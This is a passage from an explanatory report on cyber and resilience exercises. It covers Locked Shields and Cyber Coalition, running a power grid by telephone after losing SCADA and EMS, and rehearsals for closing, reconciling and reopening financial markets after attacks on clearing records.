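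There is little good evidence on how much participants learn. Mäses and colleagues surveyed participants after the 2022 exercise, and 238 blue-team members responded, a rate of about 10 percent. Of all respondents, 93 percent would recommend Locked Shields to a colleague. But people who disliked the exercise may not have answered, and a recommendation doesn't show that anyone's skills improved. The researchers did not test players before and after the exercise because they had limited access to the teams and could not realistically repeat such complicated tasks.

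About 13 percent of the blue-team respondents commented on scoring. They mainly complained that they didn't understand the system and that graders didn't explain their marks. One wrote that a training exercise should not be "a game to be scored", but players seem divided on this. In 2021 the organizers withheld the overall ranking and tried to focus on individual feedback, but most teams posted their totals in the chat to work out who had won.

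Tammsoo's interviews give a better idea of what teams do, but there were only seven, held about nine months after the event. Teams J and P prepared most thoroughly, automated a great deal and scored highest, but they had also set out to win. Team H mainly wanted to give as many people as possible the experience, and by its own estimate 60 to 70 percent of its members were new. With only four teams, Tammsoo cannot separate the effects of preparation, experience and ambition. Team H could easily have learned more than the winners without this showing in its score.

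An earlier study by Granåsen and Andersson, which Tammsoo summarizes, used a richer design that combined six methods, including automatic monitoring, intrusion logs, observers' reports and surveys. It examined Baltic Cyber Shield, a predecessor of Locked Shields. They concluded that no single measure is enough to judge a team. Teams whose internal communication broke down lost points because they failed to report incidents in time.

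Much of this research comes from people close to the exercise. Mäses and his co-authors helped organize it, and Pihelgas wrote his 2019 paper at CCDCOE. Rain Ottis, who supervised Tammsoo, has served on the white team throughout the series, according to his *Learning from Cybersecurity Exercises* (2024). These researchers have access that outsiders lack and are frank about several flaws, but an independent before-and-after study would be more convincing.

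### What a score says about a country

Berylia is fictional, but CCDCOE says more than 100 industry partners help to make the exercise authentic. They include Siemens, Ericsson and Hitachi Energy, which supply equipment to real power and telephone networks. Their involvement is a good reason to think players learn skills that work outside the game, since someone who has kept a Siemens controller running under attack has learned something useful about those controllers.

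A high score in Locked Shields shows that a country can assemble a strong response team for a planned event, which is valuable but a long way from national readiness. The blue teams know the date of the attack months in advance and bring their best people. The score doesn't show whether the controllers in the country's own power stations have the latest security updates, or whether anyone would notice an intruder there at three in the morning.

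Making the exercise fair also makes it less realistic. In a real crisis, a team that kept the intruders out would have little to explain to the press. Mäses and colleagues point out that if Locked Shields worked that way, good technical defenders would have fewer chances to earn points for crisis communication. The tasks are therefore only loosely connected, which lets the organizers compare teams but gives players less practice with how one failure causes the next. Smeets and Achberger, researchers at ETH Zurich, add that the exercise ends with a winner, while real cyber operations continue and have no such clear result.

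In the 2026 Cyber Coalition exercise, teams defended copies of their own countries for seven days. Planners wrote broad storylines, which each country adapted to its own infrastructure. The Irish Times reports that Ireland's two teams had to protect a classified network, the energy grid, and military and GPS systems that relied on satellites. A map showed which teams' virtual grids were still working. One Irish team's dot turned red for 10 or 15 minutes, while the other's stayed green throughout.

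This tests something closer to national readiness, provided the copy is accurate. A country may hesitate to reproduce its worst weaknesses on a range it shares with more than 30 others, and any weakness its engineers don't know about won't be in the copy. Alan Sewell, one of Cyber Coalition's lead planners, also said the exercise did not use AI "at the moment". The planners had security and ethical concerns. During the same week, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, warned that AI could cut the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it to hours or even minutes. The Irish teams may therefore have practised against a slower enemy than they would face in a real attack.

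## Running the power grid without control-system visibility

Real control rooms have live maps of the grid, much like the one in Cyber Coalition, and an intruder in the network behind the map could blank it or make it show false information. The operators would then have to keep the grid running, or restart it, using telephones, paper and people at the equipment. Utilities have plans for this and some have practised parts of them, but GridEx has never tested them on real equipment.

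### What operators normally see and do

A power grid stores very little energy, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at each moment. If they produce too little, the generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal value, 60 hertz (Hz) in North America. If they produce too much, the frequency rises.

Operators keep track of this through telemetry, the stream of measurements from the field. At each large substation, a remote terminal unit (RTU) reads the voltages, the currents and the position of every circuit breaker, and sends the readings to a control center every few seconds. There, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers the readings and sounds an alarm when a value goes outside its limits. It also carries commands back to the substations, so an operator can open a breaker 100 kilometres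 away with a mouse click.

The energy management system (EMS) is the software that uses these data to run the grid. One program in it, the state estimator, calculates the voltages and power flows that best fit all the readings. If meters show 300 megawatts (MW) flowing into a substation and 200 MW flowing out, at least one meter is wrong, and readings from nearby substations help to identify which. A second program, contingency analysis, uses this estimate to predict what would happen if any one line or generator failed next. A third, automatic generation control (AGC), sends power stations new output targets every few seconds.

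Control centers also need to know what is happening on neighboring companies' grids, because power flows between them. They exchange live data through the Inter-Control Center Communications Protocol (ICCP). A regional operator such as PJM depends heavily on these links because its member utilities own the substations.

### Area control error

AGC needs a number that tells it whether its own part of the grid is producing too much or too little. That number is the area control error (ACE). In simplified form, which leaves out corrections for faulty metering, it is:

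ACE = (actual − scheduled interchange) − 10B × (actual − scheduled frequency)

Interchange is the net power the area sends to its neighbours. B, the frequency bias, is how much the area's output should change by itself when the frequency changes. It is negative because generators automatically produce more when the frequency falls. Engineers state B in MW per 0.1 Hz, and the factor of 10 converts it to MW per Hz.

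Suppose an area is sending out 50 MW less than it promised, its B is −100 MW per 0.1 Hz, and the frequency is 0.03 Hz low. Then:

ACE = −50 − 10 × (−100) × (−0.03) = −50 − 30 = −80 MW

The area is 80 MW short. It owes its neighbours the missing 50 MW, and because the frequency is low, it should be sending another 30 MW to help. AGC would signal its power stations to produce 80 MW more.

The frequency term keeps AGC in one area from correcting another area's imbalance. If a power station fails in one area and the frequency drops by the same 0.03 Hz, generators in another area automatically send out an extra 30 MW. That second area's interchange is then 30 MW above schedule, the two terms cancel, and AGC does not adjust its generators.

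### When only the frequency is left

If the area in this example lost its readings from the lines to its neighbours, its operators could still measure the frequency with a meter plugged into any wall socket. They would know the second term of the formula but not the first. The table shows four situations they could not tell apart.

| Interchange compared with schedule | Frequency | ACE | Correct action |
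|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW above | 0.03 Hz low | +70 MW | Reduce output |
| 30 MW above | 0.03 Hz low | 0 | None |
| 50 MW below | 0.03 Hz low | −80 MW | Raise output by 80 MW |
| 200 MW below | 0.03 Hz low | −230 MW | Raise output by 230 MW |

The operators know that the interconnected grid as a whole is short of power, but they can't tell whether their area is causing the shortage or helping to cover it. Raising output would help restore the frequency in every row, but in the first two it could also overload a line they can no longer monitor.

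Grid frequency can reveal a distant disturbance but gives little information about its cause, as a recent event showed. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia caused about 3,800 MW of demand to switch to backup power, according to *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation to PJM's members (Wharton, 2026). It was the largest such transfer PJM had experienced. The blogger kilovar1959, in *Three Points on One Interconnection*, puts the figure at almost 3,000 MW and identifies the demand as data centers, whose protective equipment had reacted to a brief dip in voltage. The sudden loss of demand raised the frequency to almost 60.1 Hz, and home meters in Virginia and Ohio recorded the rise. An operator in Ohio with only such a meter would have known at once that the grid had too much power, but would have had to telephone around to find out that the cause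 was in Virginia.

Frequency is much more useful when an area is cut off from its neighbours, forming an electrical island. The island has no interchange, so a low frequency can only mean that the island itself needs more generation or fewer customers. This is why operators can begin to restart a grid with so few instruments.

### What is lost, and in what order

The effects of a failure depend on which layer fails. The table lists the cases roughly from least to most serious. Most of the substitutes come from a 2017 study by NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the US transmission grid.

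| What fails | What operators lose | Manual substitute |
|---|---|---|
| ICCP | Live data from other control centers | Phone calls to neighbours |
| EMS, with SCADA still working | State estimation, contingency analysis and usually AGC | Studies on separate computers, a backup ACE calculation, fixed schedules for generators |
| Links to some substations | Readings and remote switching there | Staff at the substation, whose readings someone may type into SCADA |
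| SCADA | All live readings and remote switching, and with them the EMS functions | Staff at many substations, paper diagrams and spreadsheets |

When SCADA fails, operators stop receiving new readings, although the last values may stay on the screen and look normal. Without current readings, the state estimator can't run, and neither can the contingency analysis that depends on it. Automatic generation control can't calculate the area control error, so operators have to switch it off before it acts on old data. The power stays on at this point because the generators and protective relays have their own local controls. But demand keeps changing, and each hour the operators know less about how close the grid is to its limits.

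With AGC off, the control center can phone each power station and give it a fixed output for the next hour, based on a demand forecast, while a few stations adjust to cover the difference. AGC would correct the 80 MW shortfall in the earlier example within minutes and keep adjusting. Without it, an operator has to get the tie-line flows by phone, calculate the shortfall and call a power station, and by then the shortfall may have changed to 40 MW or 150 MW.

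Failures of this kind happen without any attacker. ERCOT (2026), which runs most of the Texas grid, has an event category for a control center that loses enough monitoring or control to degrade its decisions for 30 minutes or more. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* includes a break that interrupted SCADA (control-system) communications for eleven and a half hours. In another case, an error in a routine update of the grid model produced an abnormal area control error (ACE), a measure of power imbalance, and automatic generation control (AGC) sent invalid instructions to a whole fleet of generators. Wrong data are arguably more dangerous than missing data, because operators who can see that data are missing will at least start telephoning.

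Backup equipment can fail too. In June 2026, NERC published one lesson called "SCADA Failover Event" (a failover is the switch from a failed system to its backup) and another about telecommunications lost through poor oversight of a contractor (*Lessons Learned Posted*, 2026).

An earlier NERC lesson, which PJM (2025) presented to its members, covers a loss of monitoring and control after communications failed between two control centers. Its recommendations include adding redundant servers to avoid "split-brain logic", in which two servers lose contact, each treats the other as failed, and both may try to take charge. The backup was meant to make the grid safer, but it also created a new way to lose visibility. The lesson also recommends keeping operations staff at the backup center during routine work and keeping the EMS servers where staff are on site.

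### Restarting a grid by telephone

FERC and NERC studied how organizations would cope with a widespread blackout combined with a loss of SCADA or EMS, a much worse case than a software fault (FERC, 2017). The study team reviewed eight volunteer organizations with major responsibilities for the grid. It read their plans, visited all of them and asked what they would do in five cases, ranging from a few RTUs that had stopped communicating to a failure of the control system at a generator needed for the restart.

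All eight said they could still carry out their restoration plans, but more slowly and with many more people. Their answers let us follow the process step by step.

The control center first calls a blackstart plant, a power station that can start without outside electricity. Most large stations need outside power to run their pumps and fans before they can generate their own. If communications were down, blackstart staff at one of the eight organizations would start the generator without waiting for the call, but would not connect it to the grid until told to.

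Meanwhile, crews drive to the substations along the cranking path, the chain of lines that carries power from the blackstart plant to the next power station. An operator tells a crew by phone or radio which breaker to close. The crew closes it and reports the voltage. In the control room, a scribe records the step, and at some utilities a "pinner" moves a coloured pin on a paper diagram to show that the line is live.

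Substation meters usually show amperes, but control centers work in megawatts, so operators keep conversion tables. A reading of 500 amperes on a 230-kilovolt line means about 199 megavolt-amperes (√3 × 230 × 0.5), so the line is carrying at most about 199 megawatts. Someone who mistakenly used the 115-kilovolt column would get half the correct figure.

The operator then reconnects customers in small blocks, because too large a block can slow the generator until it trips. Refrigerators and air conditioners that have been off for hours all start together, so a district may draw much more power than before the blackout. One generator runs in isochronous mode, adjusting its output to hold the frequency constant. Staff at the power station report the frequency by phone, and the operator uses a spreadsheet to check how much spare capacity the island has left before adding the next block.

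Several such islands can grow at once. Joining two requires specially trained staff, who must match the islands' frequency and voltage before closing the last breaker. Some of the organizations said they might keep the islands apart if they didn't know whether an intruder was still in SCADA, since a second attack would then black out one island instead of the whole region.

According to FERC, the organizations didn't need the state estimator or contingency analysis in the early stages of restoring power, when little of the grid is live. These tools become more important as the islands join up and the number of possible failures grows. One organization planned a separate model that staff would update every few hours from readings collected by hand. Others wanted to use phasor measurement units, precise sensors that send their data over a separate system.

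The finding that all eight could manage rests on limited evidence. The study team had sought out organizations it considered competent, with experience of blackouts, hurricanes or severe winters. It examined documents and asked questions but didn't have anyone operate equipment. The organizations' operators had trained for losing SCADA in normal operations, but most of the eight had never included that loss in a restoration exercise, so their confidence rested on untried plans.

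The few that had practised it found gaps. They wanted security escorts for crews at remote substations and refresher training for staff who don't normally read meters there. They also improved their reporting forms after using them.

### Plum Island

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, built a small grid to find out what happens when people try to run one without control-system visibility. The program, Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems (RADICS), aimed to restore electricity within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider. It ran seven exercises between 2017 and October 2020, according to DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021).

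The exercise took place on Plum Island, which lies off Long Island in New York and is about the size of Central Park. Engineers from the University of Illinois built miniature substations there and connected them with real power lines. They used types of equipment common in North America, and a red team attacked it during the exercise.

The best-documented exercise is the fourth, which ran from 1 to 7 November 2018 as part of Liberty Eclipse, the Energy Department's series. *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018) describes the design. In the scenario, much of the US grid had been down for a month, and the batteries at power stations and substations were empty. Dozens of people from utilities and industry groups, including Duke Energy and the New York Power Authority, formed two fictional companies, Utility A and Utility B, each with its own control center.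 They had to restart a grid of live 13.2-kilovolt lines while researchers tested seven DARPA-funded projects. One added a second layer of sensors and communications for emergencies, and another used a balloon to look for signs of live equipment.

Utility B also received an emergency order from the energy secretary to keep one derelict laboratory, Building 257, powered whatever else happened. Inflatable tube figures like those at car dealerships showed whether the building had electricity. The utility decided it couldn't trust its computers and sent workers to operate the switches by hand, which restored power to the building and its substation.

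The planners kept adding attacks, including a "wiper" that destroys data. Newman (2018) reported in WIRED that on the Wednesday a cyberattack tripped the breakers in all seven low-voltage substations, and the players had to start again from nothing. On the island, a team could lose a restored substation again an hour later, whereas in a tabletop exercise it can move on to the next question.

The exercises also exposed problems with the tools. Tim Yardley, who led work on the testbed, said in the University of Illinois' *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration* that some tools made assumptions that probably wouldn't hold in a real restoration. DARPA says that sensors from a related program, which detect unusual software from a device's radio emissions, were at first not rugged or accurate enough for real-time use. By the final exercise, they were sending alerts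 to the defenders.

In that exercise, three simulated utilities had to supply power to each other for five days. Many players joined remotely because of the pandemic. For the first time, staff from utilities and the National Guard ran the tools instead of watching the researchers use them. DARPA concluded that the tools could catch threats on a grid. Twelve private organizations sent teams during the two years the Energy Department was a partner.

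DARPA's account gives no restoration times and doesn't compare teams with and without the tools, so we can't tell from it how much time the tools saved or whether seven days is realistic. The island's grid was also easier to restore than a real region's in some ways. A worker could reach any substation quickly, while a utility crew might have to cross a blacked-out city. High-voltage lines hundreds of kilometres long also create voltage problems that a 13.2-kilovolt network on a small island doesn't have. Still, RADICS made operators work on real equipment while someone interfered with it, which the FERC study couldn't do.

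The Energy Department has kept the format. Its Liberty Eclipse exercise brought together experts from six utilities in October 2023, according to DOE's *Practicing Defense and Resilience at Liberty Eclipse* (2024).

### Ukraine, December 2015

Utility B's decision had a real precedent. In December 2015, attackers used the control systems of three distribution companies in western Ukraine to open breakers and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The companies sent workers to close the breakers by hand and, as Sobczak notes, restored power within hours.

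This is good evidence that manual switching works, but the task was much easier than the one on Plum Island. The companies distributed power locally, and the high-voltage grid that supplied them stayed live, so their crews had to reconnect customers but didn't have to start a blackstart plant or join electrical islands.

Restoring normal operations took far longer than restoring power. Two months later, the US government's response team for industrial control systems reported that all three Ukrainian companies were still running under constraints. A distribution company can therefore keep supplying customers for weeks with damaged control systems. A transmission operator has a harder job, because a line that overloads unnoticed can cause others to fail. The North American blackout of August 2003, which affected some 50 million people, began with failures in Ohio that a utility's operators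 didn't see because their alarm software had stopped working.

### How long people can keep it up

The first limit is battery life. FERC found that substation batteries are typically designed to last at least eight hours, but all eight organizations thought that full restoration after a widespread blackout could take more than a day, even with SCADA. Some had permanent generators at the substations on their restoration paths. At other substations, a crew has to arrive before the batteries run out to switch off nonessential equipment or bring a portable generator. The generators also need fuel, and one organization pointed out that a power outage could trap a fuel truck behind an electric garage door.

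Staffing becomes the main problem after that. Most of the organizations planned 12-hour shifts, with 16 hours as the emergency maximum. To keep one person at each of 100 substations around the clock, a utility would need 200 people a day, before allowing for rest days or sending people in pairs. FERC's participants would staff only some substations, and less specialized staff would stay to read the meters while skilled switching crews moved on. Many substations have no water, food or toilet, and nearby hotels may have no power. One organization had arranged for helicopters in case roads were blocked.

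Relying on voice circuits limits how much information reaches the control room. If those 100 substations each made a two-minute call every 15 minutes, the calls would total 800 minutes an hour and occupy at least 14 people full time. The readings would still be up to 15 minutes old, compared with a few seconds for SCADA. If the voice network also failed, the crews could do very little, because they wait for instructions before switching anything.

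Estimates of the time needed for analysis vary widely. DARPA says that engineers restoring a grid without SCADA or EMS spend weeks building models of tens of thousands of points by hand, and that software from Carnegie Mellon University can do the job in seconds or minutes. Later in the same account, it says the manual method takes several days. Some of FERC's participants avoid most of this work by starting from saved studies and entering only what has changed. DARPA was also promoting the new tool, so its figure of weeks may fit an unprepared utility better than a well-prepared one.

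None of these sources gives a tested maximum for manual operation. They seem to suggest that a well-staffed utility could manage for a few days and a distribution company could continue for weeks, as the Ukrainian ones did. For a large transmission grid in a heat wave, with little spare capacity and no contingency analysis, even a few days would be risky. Operators would probably have to run lines well below their limits and might have to disconnect customers to do so.

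Experts also disagree about whether utilities are ready. Yardley told a Senate committee in October 2018 that they could handle the logistics of a traditional black start, but that he feared they weren't prepared for an attack that "eliminates our ability to trust the systems", as quoted by the meter maker Landis+Gyr. Both he and FERC can be right, because FERC mostly asked what utilities would do without data, and they answered that they would send people, while Yardley was worried about data and equipment that only appear to work. A crew can check a voltage on a meter, but it can't see whether someone has changed the settings in a digital relay, which might trip the line as soon as it carries power.

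### What GridEx has discussed

GridEx has dealt with the problem mainly through discussion. NERC left blackstart out of past exercises because it would "limit the ability of all participants to remain fully engaged", according to planning documents quoted in E&E News' *DOE to vet grid’s ability to reboot after a cyberattack*. The reason makes sense, since most players in a blacked-out region would spend the day waiting for a few people on the cranking path. But it means the largest exercise leaves out the hardest task, which NERC said it tests separately.

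At GridEx V, in 2019, the executive tabletop dealt with restoring the grid after a combined cyber and physical attack on electricity and natural gas, HSToday reported. Participants that year asked for more cyber exercises, and the organizers promised to look for more immersive ones with the Energy Department and the national laboratories. The GridEx VI finding about strained communications is consistent with the reliance on voice communication that FERC found. Public accounts of GridEx VIII contain little about lost data.

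The executive tabletop at GridEx VII in 2023 came closest to addressing control-system visibility. It covered the loss of data between control centers and a long disruption of energy markets, and produced recommendations on both.

The first issue looks more serious for a regional operator than it does in the FERC study. FERC concluded that ICCP isn't critical to restoration because the transmission operators who do the switching have their own SCADA. That is true for a utility that owns its substations. But a regional operator without ICCP would have to phone its members to learn what is happening on their lines, and each member would see only its own part of the grid. Several utilities could each make a sensible decision and together overload a line between them.

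In much of North America, energy markets decide which power stations run. Generators submit offers, and the regional operator's software picks the cheapest combination that the lines can carry, first for the following day and then again every few minutes. If the software or its data are unavailable for an afternoon, operators can keep the last schedule and adjust it by phone. After a week, the schedule no longer fits the weather or accounts for stations that have broken down, and somebody has to decide which stations run without knowing current prices. Gas-fired stations still have to buy fuel, and their owners may not know what they will be paid for the electricity.

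The executives could discuss who would make those choices, but they couldn't test whether a control room could dispatch hundreds of power stations by phone for a week, or whether the companies would keep buying gas on the promise that someone would settle the bills later.

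## Closing and reopening financial markets in simulation

At GridEx VII, the executives had to consider who would settle the electricity bills after a long disruption. In stock and bond markets, an attacker could target the settlement process itself. A stock exchange can often restart its computers within hours, but it can't safely reopen while banks and brokers disagree about who owns what. Financial firms and governments have rehearsed this problem since 2011, mostly by talking it through.

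### From a trade to a change of owner

When an investor buys shares, the exchange matches the order with a seller's in a fraction of a second. The trade is then only a promise to hand over the shares and money later, usually on the next business day in the United States.

Clearing is the work done between a trade and its settlement, which is the final exchange of shares for money. A clearinghouse takes the other side of each firm's trade, so the buyer's firm owes it money and the seller's firm owes it shares. If one firm collapses, the other still gets what it was promised. The clearinghouse collects a deposit, called margin, to cover its losses if that happens. It also nets the trades, reducing each firm's purchases and sales to one amount per security.

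Netting saves an enormous number of transfers, but it also makes errors hard to see. Suppose firm B sells 1,000 shares to firm A, and A sells 900 of them to firm C. An intruder then changes the 900 to 90 in the clearinghouse's records. (The numbers are invented.)

| Firm | Correct result | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A | Receives 100 | Receives 910 |
| B | Delivers 1,000 | Delivers 1,000 |
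| C | Receives 900 | Receives 90 |

The firms deliver 1,000 shares and receive 1,000 in both columns, so checking the totals won't reveal the error. Somebody has to compare the entry with the records at A or C to find it. Until then, C is missing 810 shares that it may already have sold to someone else, and the clearinghouse is asking for margin on the wrong positions.

Corrupted records can therefore be worse than an outage, just as wrong readings can be worse than missing ones in a grid control room. The last good records are normally still there after an outage, but firms with corrupted records may keep trading for hours or days, with each new trade building on false data. Ordinary backups may not help, because large firms continuously copy their data to a second site to survive a fire or flood, and the copy will include any false entry within seconds.

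### Who has rehearsed it

The best-documented series is Quantum Dawn, run every two years by SIFMA, the trade association for US brokers, investment banks and asset managers. The Department of Homeland Security asked SIFMA to continue the program, according to SIFMA's *Quantum Dawn Cybersecurity Exercises*. The UK held two exercises called Waking Shark, in 2011 and 2013, and now has the SIMEX series. In 2014, the US Treasury and the financial industry began the Hamilton series of smaller tabletop exercises. The G7 Cyber Expert Group, which coordinates the seven countries' cybersecurity policy for the financial sector, runs exercises for ministries, central banks and regulators.

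| Exercise | Date | Participants | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking Shark II | 12 November 2013 | About 220 people | A hostile state attacks UK wholesale markets over three days |
| Quantum Dawn VI | November 2021 | Financial firms worldwide | Ransomware at institutions that hold securities for others |
| Quantum Dawn VII | 14–16 November 2023 | Over 1,000 people, over 170 institutions | Outage at a company used to trade US government debt |
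| G7 exercise | 17 April 2024 | 23 authorities and private participants | Large cyberattack on market infrastructure in all G7 countries |
| SIMEX 24 | Announced 2 October 2024 | UK authorities and financial firms | Infrastructure failure that shuts down the whole sector |
| Quantum Dawn VIII | 4–6 November 2025 | About 1,000 people, over 100 institutions | Hurricane, cut undersea cable and ransomware at a clearinghouse |
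| G7 exercise | 18 May 2026 | Finance ministries, central banks and regulators | Large cyberattack in all G7 countries |

The 2023 count comes from *SIFMA’s Quantum Dawn VII After-Action Report* by Protiviti, the consulting firm that works on the series, and the 2025 count comes from SIFMA (2026). The 2024 G7 figures come from a UK government notice, *G7 Cyber Expert Group conducts cross-border coordination exercise in the financial sector*, and the date comes from Counter Terror Business' *G7 Cyber Expert Group carries out cross-border coordination exercise*.

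Almost all of these exercises tested only decisions and communication. In Quantum Dawn IV, in November 2017, technical staff also defended systems on a cyber range on the first day, and the institutions practised their crisis communications on the second. SIFMA does not describe a similar hands-on day in any later edition.

### Deciding to close

An exchange can halt trading on its own systems, but the effect depends on whether traders can go elsewhere. When a software problem stopped the New York Stock Exchange for more than three hours in July 2015, other exchanges handled the orders and most investors barely noticed. Clearing is harder to replace, because a single subsidiary of the Depository Trust and Clearing Corporation (DTCC) clears nearly all US share trades, and firms couldn't easily switch to a competitor if it stopped.

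In Quantum Dawn III, held in September 2015, players first dealt with attacks on their own firms. Rolling attacks then hit the stock exchanges and other trading platforms, disrupting trading without forcing a close. Finally, the overnight settlement process failed at a clearinghouse. The settlement failure is the hardest problem because the exchange works the next morning, but there is no reliable record of the previous day's trades.

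Closing early limits the damage, since someone will have to check every trade that happens after the corruption. But it also stops investors from selling when they need cash, prevents funds from valuing their holdings, and can cause panic if the suspected attack turns out to be a software fault. Bond markets are harder to close because traders mostly deal with each other directly rather than through a central exchange. SIFMA recommends closing times for US bond markets, but firms don't have to follow them.

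The Bank of England's 2024 Cyber Stress Test looked at decisions made under this kind of uncertainty. Firms modelled suspected, confirmed and longer-lasting versions of an attack affecting settlement. Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* reports that the firms had mature response capabilities but didn't fully understand how their decisions could affect financial stability. For example, a bank might reasonably hold back payments to protect itself, but other banks may need that money to make their own payments. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) adds that many services for large payments are so specialized that a customer may not be able to switch to another provider.

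The Bank's Financial Policy Committee expects firms to be able to complete important payments by the end of the day they are due. It has also accepted that when data may be corrupt, trying to meet that deadline could do more harm than missing it. This seems right, but it leaves the people in charge with a difficult judgement on the day.

Waking Shark II revealed more basic problems. Its report recommended that a single industry body coordinate communications during an attack, and it reminded firms to tell the police, which some had apparently not considered. Taylor Wessing's *Bank of England announces completion of latest exercise* (2024) describes SIMEX 24 as involving a failure that required the whole UK financial sector to shut down and restart. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) lists the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the trade body UK Finance as partners.

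### Unsettled trades and trusted data

When a market closes, there are many trades that have been agreed but not settled. The authorities can settle the trades on schedule, postpone settlement, or cancel them.

Cancelling trades hurts people who have already acted on them. An investor who sold shares to buy bonds would still have to pay for the bonds if the share sale were cancelled. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled thousands of trades in January 2023, after an error made its computers skip the opening auction in some shares. It could do this because it knew which trades the error had affected. After an attack on the records, nobody would know at first which trades were affected, so postponing settlement is probably the only fair choice for the first day.

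Engineers then look for a backup of the records from before the intruder got in. An older backup is more likely to be clean, but it leaves more trades to reconstruct. If the last clean copy is from Monday night and the market closed at 11 on Tuesday morning, they need to rebuild Tuesday's trades from the exchange's log and the records of the buyers' and sellers' firms. An intruder who altered the clearinghouse's database would have to alter all of these in the same way to avoid detection.

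Reconciliation is the comparison of these records. Computers can confirm most trades if the share, price, quantity and parties all match. People have to look into the rest, often by phoning the other firm.

### From the Hamilton exercises to Sheltered Harbor

The Hamilton exercises produced the clearest example of a finding that led to a lasting change. The Treasury has published much less about these exercises than SIFMA has about Quantum Dawn, but the industry has described this result. Participants worked through an attack that destroyed or corrupted a bank's customer records and their backups. They realized that the bank's customers could lose access to their money for a long time, and that customers of healthy banks might then start withdrawing theirs.

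Banks and brokers responded by setting up Sheltered Harbor, a nonprofit initiative begun in 2015. Every night, a participating institution copies its essential account data into a standard format that another company's software can read, encrypts the copy and stores it in a vault. The vault is cut off from the institution's ordinary network, and nobody can change a stored copy. If the institution can't restore its own systems, it sends the copy to a restoration platform arranged in advance, which gives customers basic access to their accounts.

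By late 2017, Sheltered Harbor's participants held roughly 400 million US accounts. The initiative later put their share at roughly 70 percent of US deposit accounts. These figures are old and self-reported, but they suggest that it reached most customers quickly. Reaching most banks would have been harder, because a few large banks hold a very large share of the accounts and the rest are spread across thousands of small banks and credit unions. Participation is voluntary. An institution can join before it has a working vault, so the share of accounts with a tested copy is probably lower than the share at member institutions.

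The vault also solves only part of the problem. Its account balances from the previous night would help a customer who needs to pay rent, but it doesn't contain the trades from Tuesday morning, and a clearinghouse couldn't use it to determine which of two firms is right about a sale. If an intruder had been changing balances slowly for a month, the latest copies would contain the false balances too.

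### Calculating the earliest reopening

The following example uses invented numbers. A clearinghouse discovers corrupted records on Tuesday, and the market closes at 11:00, after firms have made 10 million trades. Engineers need until 20:00 to restore a clean copy and run the first comparison, in which 150,000 trades, or 1.5 percent, don't match. Working through the night, all the firms together can resolve 6,000 an hour.

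Reconciliation time = 150,000 ÷ 6,000 = 25 hours

The firms finish at 21:00 on Wednesday. They need nine hours to recalculate margin, arrange funding and test their connections, so they are ready at 06:00 on Thursday, in time for the market to open at its normal time of 09:30. The table shows the results for other mismatch rates if everything else stays the same and the market opens only at 09:30.

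| Trades that don't match | Time to resolve them | Firms ready | Earliest opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (50,000) | 8 h 20 min | Wednesday 13:20 | Thursday |
| 1.5% (150,000) | 25 h | Thursday 06:00 | Thursday |
| 2% (200,000) | 33 h 20 min | Thursday 14:20 | Friday |

Going from 0.5 to 1.5 percent triples the work but doesn't delay the opening, while going to 2 percent delays it by a full day. On Wednesday afternoon, the people in charge need to know how many trades remain and whether firms are resolving 6,000 an hour. If they announce a Thursday opening and then miss it, they may damage confidence more than if they had said Friday from the start.

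The 25-hour estimate is optimistic, because staff get tired and the last few thousand cases are likely to be the hardest. If one resolution in ten is wrong and somebody has to redo it, the work takes almost 28 hours. Many of Tuesday's trades were also due to settle on Wednesday, before reconciliation had finished, so the authorities would have to postpone settlement whatever they decided about the opening.

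Firms could save time by reconciling the largest trades first and reopening with some small ones unresolved. This is sensible if everyone agrees beforehand on how much can be left unresolved. Otherwise, firms that are ready will press for an early opening, while the firm with the most unmatched trades will want to wait.

### Reconnecting to a firm that was attacked

Accurate records aren't enough if firms are afraid to connect to each other. In Quantum Dawn VIII, ransomware hit a fictional clearinghouse, ACME Clearing, which disconnected itself to contain the infection. DTCC then cut it off from its own clearing and settlement systems. A state claimed responsibility on social media for the ransomware and the cut cable. A Category 5 hurricane had also flooded data centers in New Jersey and kept essential staff out of their offices.

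A firm can decide alone to disconnect from an attacked company and do it in minutes, but before reconnecting it needs evidence that the company has removed the intruder and restored clean data. SIFMA recommends that firms ask for clear attestations and forensic evidence, and that more of them adopt the reconnection protocols it developed with DTCC. A shared procedure would save a great deal of time, because if 200 customers each sent ACME Clearing a different questionnaire, its security staff would have to answer them while still repairing the damage. The G7 Cyber Expert Group has also published best practice on reconnection.

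On 8 November 2023, six days before Quantum Dawn VII, a real ransomware attack hit the US brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest bank. The firm, which cleared trades in US government debt, disconnected its systems and reportedly sent settlement details to other companies by messenger, on a USB stick. It temporarily owed its settlement bank, BNY Mellon, about $9 billion, and its parent had to provide money. The market kept working because only one firm was offline, but the same outage at a clearinghouse would have stopped it.

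Quantum Dawn VII simulated the failure of a fictional company that provided a cloud-hosted service for trading US government debt. Protiviti reports that many institutions were already used to losing an important supplier and had procedures for it. The results of the 2025 exercise were more mixed. Nearly two-thirds of participants were highly confident that their organization could handle several crises at once, but they found the cable cut the most challenging part. Only 35 percent reported having credentials that would let essential staff through police cordons. The confidence figure comes from live polling of participants, who did not have to get a flooded data center running again, so it shows only how prepared they felt.

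On 1 October 2020, a hardware fault stopped trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and the backup didn't take over. The exchange could have restarted its system that afternoon, but a restart would have wiped out orders that brokers had sent. Many brokers weren't ready to deal with that, so the market stayed closed all day. The exchange and the brokers then worked out rules for resuming trading. Planners of an AI halt would likewise need to settle restart conditions in advance.

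### September 11 and Hurricane Sandy

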